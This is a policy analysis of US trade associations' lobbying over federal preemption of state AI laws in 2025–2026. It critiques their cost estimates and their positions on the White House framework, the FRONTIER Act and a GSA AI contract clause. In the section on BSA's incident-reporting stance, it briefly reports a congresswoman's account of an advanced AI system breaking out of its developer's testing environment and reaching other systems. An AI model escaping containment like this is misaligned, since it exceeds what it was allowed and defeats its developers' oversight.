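Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the moratorium, agreed to a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to try to save it. The compromise would have cut the ban to five years and let states regulate matters such as child online safety and artists' voices, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. TechNet applauded the agreement. But Blackburn abandoned it a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the moratorium (Morgan and Shepardson, 2025, *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*). Only Senator Thom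 Tillis voted to keep it. Seventeen Republican governors had urged Congress to drop the moratorium.

The vote was a defeat for the moratorium, but the margin probably exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Hung (2026) calls the vote a "clear rejection" in a law journal article, but Cruz himself voted to remove the provision, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank on the other side of the dispute, attributed the result to how the drafters had adapted the measure to the budget rules, and did not think that almost all senators opposed a ban on state AI laws.

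The Chamber still claimed some success. Its *2025 Annual Report* says it "pursued and won" House passage of the moratorium and successfully advocated for the government to consider states' AI rules in federal funding decisions, as part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

The House passed the moratorium as part of a huge tax bill that won by one vote, so many members may have voted for the bill for other reasons. The Chamber's influence is also hard to separate from that of other supporters. The measure was the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

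### The Chamber's cost estimates

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill. The Chamber and CCIA both published cost estimates that month in support of overriding state laws.

While lobbying the Senate for the moratorium, the Chamber surveyed 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees between June 6 and June 26, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). One-third of owners said they would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. These are predictions, and most of the owners had probably never had to comply with such rules.

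The survey also found that 77% of small businesses using AI said "limits on the technology" would hurt them, according to the *U.S. Chamber's Latest Empowering Small Business Report*. The Chamber later cited this figure as proof of the harm from patchwork regulation. But a single federal law could also limit the technology, so the figure is not evidence about differences between state laws.

The Chamber based its estimate of job losses on a study of Colorado's 2024 law by the Common Sense Institute, which projected that the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the law. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) explained that the Chamber then used an economic model to apply the law's effects nationwide. In one calculation, small businesses' investment in AI slowed by 0.17%, which could eliminate 92,000 jobs. In another, productivity fell by 1%, as the institute had projected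 for Colorado, and the country lost up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

These numbers depend on the Colorado study's forecast for a law that never took effect. They also measure the cost of strict rules everywhere, not of rules that differ from state to state. If Congress passed Colorado's 2024 law for the whole country, there would be no patchwork, but the model would presumably predict much the same losses. The estimate therefore supports lighter regulation more than it supports preemption.

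Crenshaw and Richards also calculated that California's new privacy, cybersecurity and automated-decision rules would cost a small business there nearly $16,000 a year. They warned that the 29.2 million small businesses in other states would face significant costs to operate in all markets. They gave the example of a coffee shop owner who wants to use AI to expand across state lines, though most coffee shops don't plan to operate in every state.

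### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

CCIA claimed on November 28 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035, which it suggested would be enough to send every adult citizen a $2,500 "AI dividend check". Cheaper contracts would account for $39 billion and higher tax receipts for $561 billion.

To get the first figure, CCIA started with federal spending on professional services such as consulting, which it put at about $1.3 trillion over ten years. It assumed that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive and that preemption would increase contractors' use of AI by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

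The calculation works only if the 20% means an extra 20 of every 100 workers. If 40 of every 100 already use AI and that number rises by 20%, only eight more benefit. The productivity gain would then be 1.2%, and the saving about $16 billion. CCIA gave no evidence for the 20%, and it assumed that competition would make contractors pass on the whole gain in lower prices.

The tax calculation has a more serious problem. CCIA used a projection, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The projection came from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. CCIA added an AI gain to each year of the Congressional Budget Office's GDP forecast, with the gain growing to $659 billion in 2035. It then multiplied each year's gain by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the government has historically collected, and added up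 the results for the ten years to get $561 billion.

But Penn Wharton projected the effect of AI, not of preemption. CCIA credited preemption with the whole gain, which in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP before 2036 if states kept their laws. CCIA's own article claims less than that: state regulation would push "most of the domestic benefits" further into the future. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain instead, preemption would raise about $56 billion in tax. CCIA called its estimate conservative because it used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic impact, but a low forecast still doesn't show how much of the gain depends on preemption.

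Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion. CCIA then lowered its assumption about AI's effect on workers' productivity from 25% to 15%, which cut the savings on contracts from $65 billion to $39 billion. It also replaced a flat $120 billion a year in extra GDP with a gain that grew every year, which raised the tax estimate from $204 billion to $561 billion. CCIA did not measure the effect of any actual state AI law in either version.

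### The defense bill and the executive order

On November 18, Trump called for putting preemption in the National Defense Authorization Act, though he said a separate bill would also do. NetChoice again urged Congress to pass a temporary pause. The Chamber supported a moratorium on state and local AI rules, through either the defense bill or an executive order, according to S&P Global (2025).

The opposition from the summer returned. MacKenzie reported in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* that more than 290 state lawmakers had signed a new letter. State attorneys general from both parties told Congress that AI was enabling scams and endangering mental health, and that preemption could keep states from responding quickly, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Some prominent Republicans also opposed preemption.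 CFO Dive reported that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called taking away states' power to regulate AI "a subsidy to Big Tech".

On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though he was still looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It assigned a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off states with "onerous" laws from federal broadband money not meant for building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The funding cutoff resembled the Senate's proposal, which the Chamber had also supported, to use grants to discourage state regulation.

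An executive order, however, is a weak substitute for a law. The task force still has to persuade courts to strike down state laws, and a later president can revoke the order. TechNet called the order "an important step". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised Trump but said it was "also essential that Congress act" to make a national policy permanent.

### The January 2026 letter

On January 28, 2026, NetChoice, CCIA and CTA joined around 40 other organizations in asking Congress for preemption again. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, organized their letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), as Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* confirms. The coalition was very different from the Chamber's. Most of the other signatories were free-market think tanks and campaign groups,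 such as Americans for Tax Reform and the Goldwater Institute. The Chamber, BSA, TechNet and the Business Roundtable did not sign.

The signatories asked Congress for less than CTA had wanted in 2025, requesting only that it preempt "certain" state laws temporarily. They did not say which laws or for how long, which made the letter easier for many groups to sign but gave Congress little to put in a bill. The signatories repeated the arguments about small businesses and giving Congress time, and added that a patchwork of state laws would raise prices for consumers. They also complained that a few states could set rules for the whole country.

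The Chamber's absence does not show that it disagreed. It had asked for a permanent national policy in December, but had also supported the temporary moratorium in June to give Congress time.

Congress had still not preempted state AI laws by late November 2026. House lawmakers were rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most capable AI models, so that more protective state laws would survive.

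## Federal AI rules and what each association would accept

During the debate over the moratorium, the associations could ask Congress to block state AI laws without saying much about what should replace them. That became harder in 2026, when the White House, members of Congress and a federal purchasing agency all published proposals.

### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 20, 2026, asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under the framework, states could not regulate AI development or penalize a developer because someone else used its model unlawfully. Deployers would benefit too, because states could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. For example, a landlord may lawfully reject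 a tenant with a poor payment record, so a state rule that applies only when software makes that decision might be preempted.

States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers over data centers, and control of their own use of AI. Congress would not create a new AI regulator, but it would require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, along with features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

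The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026) was the least specific response. It applauded President Trump for a vision that would prevent a "50-state patchwork" and did not discuss any duty that Congress might impose. The Business Roundtable was almost as brief, though it asked for bipartisan legislation that "strengthens public trust".

CTA (2026) also wanted "one rulebook", but it accepted that children need special protection and that harmful deepfakes should be regulated. It asked Congress not to restrict developers' reliance on fair use when they train models on copyrighted works. BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026) welcomed the framework's support for fair access to training data. That was a generous reading, since the White House had said it believed training on copyrighted works was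 lawful but wanted the courts to decide.

NetChoice and CCIA were more guarded. NetChoice's *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide* called the framework "a positive step forward" but warned against making users show identification, and cited the group's lawsuits in Arkansas, California and Ohio. CCIA head Matt Schruers (2026) did not mention state laws in his statement. He said an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge" but did not say which proposal he meant. Both groups sue often, so Congress has reason to take such warnings seriously.

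Only BSA asked for limits on preemption. It urged "Preemption with Precision", which would leave states some "appropriate" flexibility, but it did not say which state laws should remain in force.

### The Chamber's testimony and BSA's letter

The Chamber and BSA each gave Congress a fuller account that summer. Durbin (2026) presented the Chamber's views to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on June 30 in *Marty Durbin Written Testimony*. The most concrete duties he accepted concern privacy. He supported the SECURE Data Act, which would limit how companies use personal data, let consumers delete their data and opt out of certain AI-driven decisions, and set a single national standard. He said the bill follows an approach that more than 23 states have adopted, so many of the Chamber's members presumably have similar duties already. In return, they would no longer have to follow different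 versions in different states.

On AI itself, Durbin wanted lawmakers to use existing federal and state laws before writing new ones. If AI caused a new kind of harm that no law addressed, Congress could consider targeted safeguards for high-impact uses. He gave the TAKE IT DOWN Act on deepfakes as an example of this approach. He also said that a tool for routine business analytics should not face the same regulation as one used in healthcare, housing or employment. He did not propose a particular safeguard for those fields beyond the privacy bill, and he did not divide responsibilities between developers and deployers. In his section on AI, he endorsed promoting open-source models and did not discuss frontier models, the most capable ones.

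BSA was more specific in its July 10 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee. It divided duties among developers, integrators and deployers, and it accepted a legal requirement that companies that make generative AI applications mark AI-generated images, audio and video with machine-readable marks that viewers can't see. BSA opposed visible labels because people can easily remove or fake them. It also supported a right for public figures and creators to stop unauthorized uses of their voice or likeness.

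BSA firmly opposed requiring companies to submit confidential information routinely. It held that regulators who suspected a violation could use their existing powers to request documents. This approach would protect trade secrets, but a regulator that must first suspect a violation may struggle to find problems that only the company knows about.

BSA was willing to make an exception for frontier models, saying safety rules "may be appropriate" for those that could give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with advanced cyberattacks. The rules would apply only to a model that exceeded a high threshold for training computation and also met a test of its capabilities. Requiring both would exempt weaker models, but it would also exempt a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the computation threshold.

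BSA also wanted any duty to report incidents to be limited to a narrow set, such as the theft or unauthorized modification of model weights, with reports going to one national body. On July 23, Representative Erin Houchin described an incident in which an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached other systems. In her account, nobody had stolen or altered the weights, so a rule limited to BSA's example would not have required a report.

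### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue safety reports before releasing new models, and report accidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Auditors licensed by CAISI would have checked them, and each violation could have cost $1 million.

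Few of the Chamber's members would have had these duties. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm McGuireWoods, said the requirements would not apply to companies that merely use AI in their daily operations.

The technology groups mostly praised the draft and objected to its details. NetChoice called it "a great start" but criticized its "aggressive auditing regime" and said its data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. A year earlier NetChoice had asked only for a pause on state laws, so its praise for a bill with federal obligations was a shift in emphasis. BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive" and wanted to discuss the definitions of models, the thresholds, and the rules on audits and reporting. TechNet said Americans "rightly want confidence" in safeguards, transparency and accountability, and hoped the draft would advance work on national rules.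 CTA (2026) welcomed the sponsors' collaboration without commenting on specific duties.

Unions and advocacy groups had the opposite complaint. The heads of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions called the draft a "giveaway to the AI industry", and the Tech Oversight Project said it would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, which would take about 12 days on 100,000 chips that each perform a quadrillion calculations a second. The bill requires risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and model cards (documents describing a model), according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay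 Obernolte, 2026). The duties vary with the developer's size. One cosponsor, Scott Franklin, said that coverage also depends on how much a company invests in AI research. Computation and spending both measure scale, but BSA also wanted a test of what a model can do.

Section 9(b) of the original bill would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that replaced this with floor preemption, so a state could, for example, require faster incident reports than the federal law does.

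The change would matter much less to companies that only use AI. Even the original clause shielded only developers, so it would have left Colorado's duties for deployers in place. Neither version would give a bank one national rule for scoring job applicants.

The associations' June statements predate the floor, so their views on it are best inferred from what they have asked for from preemption in general. In its July letter, BSA wanted Congress to displace "corresponding state obligations", which a floor would not do. That request is consistent with BSA's support for state flexibility in March, which could mean leaving states free on subjects that the federal law doesn't cover. CTA's "one rulebook" and Durbin's request to prevent a "fragmented state-by-state approach" are equally hard to reconcile with a floor.

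CCIA probably has the same objection. In May, it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad state AI law, arguing that the law risked creating a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Still, on November 29, Broadband Breakfast treated CCIA's willingness to accept a floor as an open question. The outlet also noted that CCIA was not among nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July. Some of the groups might still decide that a federal floor is better than no federal law, especially if they expect most states to adopt the federal standard instead of exceeding it.

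### The AI Deployer Council

On the day Trahan published her summary, seven large companies launched America's AI Deployer Council: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. Their open letter argued that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy, according to *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy* (Mills, 2026).

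John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. He also worried that a developer might abruptly shut down a model to deal with a safety problem. An airline that uses the model to reassign crews after a storm, for example, might then have no working system.

The launch is awkward for the Chamber and the Business Roundtable, which usually represent companies that buy AI. Mills did not report any criticism of either group, and the council's main complaint seems to be that policymakers in Washington listen too much to AI developers. Still, seven companies of this size would probably not have started another organization if they thought the existing ones were pressing their case hard enough.

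The Chamber's record gives them some reason to think so. In its June testimony, the Chamber did not ask for developers to share incident reports with customers, and in Colorado it had not sought more documentation for deployers than the law already required. Its members also include AI developers, which may make it reluctant to demand more from them. BSA's proposal would not solve Bailey's problem either, since incident reports would go to a single national body, not to the companies using the model.

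### The draft AI contract clause

The federal government can also set rules for AI through what it buys. In February 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for other agencies, drafted a clause for companies that sell through the government's main catalog of commercial products and services. The clause would require contractors to use only "American AI Systems", let the government use their AI for "any lawful Government purpose", and be responsible for their AI suppliers' compliance.

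In separate comments on April 3, the Chamber and TechNet both said the clause departed so far from normal commercial terms that companies might have to build special products for the government. Both also objected to the government's claim to own "custom development", which could include a fine-tuned version of a company's own model. They also opposed compliance tests based on benchmarks the government would not disclose.

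Some of the associations' other concerns reflected who their members were. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) warned that the clause could reach AI features in a contractor's ordinary HR or accounting software. A small company with a cleaning contract might then have to identify and report the AI in its payroll program. The Chamber also thought it unfair to make a contractor solely responsible for AI systems it did not own or operate.

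TechNet's *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) raised the same concerns but covered AI developers' problems in more detail. TechNet worried that the government would claim ownership of system prompts, the instructions that developers write to steer a model's behavior. It also objected to a rule barring systems from refusing to produce lawful outputs. It argued that a tool for reviewing insurance claims should not have to offer medical diagnoses just because they are legal. TechNet accepted one of the stricter duties, a 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents, as long as GSA limited it to serious events.

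However, the Chamber opposed a requirement that would help any customer that wanted to switch suppliers. GSA wanted agencies to be able to move their data to another vendor in a form from which they could rebuild their systems. The Chamber called this unworkable and said it would force software companies to reveal trade secrets, so it asked for at least one open export route instead.

The two groups also proposed different limits on foreign AI. TechNet suggested restricting systems that "foreign adversary entities" had developed, controlled, hosted or materially influenced. The Chamber wanted a tiered approach with waivers, aligned with 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets defense officials exclude suppliers that pose a supply-chain risk.

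In its comments to GSA, the Chamber may also have been responding, cautiously, to the attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It said its approach would address "real supply chain threats" while leaving vendors free to use commercial AI tools and maintain "broader business relationships", but it did not name Anthropic. A month earlier, the Chamber had not joined BSA, CCIA, TechNet and SIIA in their letter to the White House about the Anthropic dispute.

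GSA then revised the draft clause to cover only large language models, exempt purchases in which the model was incidental, and relax the limits on foreign components. BSA welcomed some of these changes in its *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026), filed on July 23, but still had "significant continued concerns".

BSA's main request was for the clause to apply only to the developers of language models, and not to companies that build other software around them, unless those companies build and run custom systems for the government. BSA argued that a software company can't control how its supplier trained a model or make the supplier accept new duties. Many of BSA's members are in that position. But if an agency buys a case-management program that runs on another company's model, it may have a contract only with the program's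 seller. BSA's version would exempt the seller, and the model's developer would not have signed anything, so the agency might be unable to enforce the clause against either.

BSA also went further than TechNet on foreign AI. It wanted GSA to permit foreign open models in products that met security and data protection requirements. Developers often fine-tune open models or use them to train smaller ones, and BSA argued that contractors cannot reliably trace the origin of the resulting models. TechNet's proposal would still have let GSA reject a product built on an adversary's model, regardless of the product's safeguards.

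On July 31, NetChoice (2026) also made its case for preemption to the Federal Trade Commission, in comments on a draft policy about the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. It asked the commission to distinguish between developers and deployers and to protect companies that add safety guardrails in good faith. It said that non-binding guidance could not replace preemption and asked the commission to advise Congress on a national law.

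### The June 2026 antitrust letter

The Chamber and TechNet did both sign a June 11, 2026 letter on competition policy, which urged the Senate Judiciary Committee to reject the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA), as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter in Opposition to AICOA S.4746* (2026) and TechNet confirm. The bill would restrict how the largest online platforms favor their own products, combine services and deal with competitors. The list of signatories in *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, also includes CCIA, NetChoice and SIIA, but not BSA, CTA or the Business Roundtable.

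The letter's signatories wrote that competition driven by AI proves that American digital markets are thriving, so Congress has no market failure to fix. They also cited the government's two court victories over Google as a sign that existing antitrust law works. But those victories weaken the first argument, because they suggest that the markets did have a serious problem.

The signatories also argued that AICOA would delay new AI products, as they believe the European Union's Digital Markets Act has done. They cited a survey by ACT, an app developers' association that also signed the letter, in which small technology firms in the EU and the UK lost an estimated $109,000 to $375,000 a year each because of delays to AI models and product launches. The survey covered AI regulation more broadly, and the Digital Markets Act does not apply in the UK, so the figures do not show how much of the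 loss came from the kind of law the Senate was considering.
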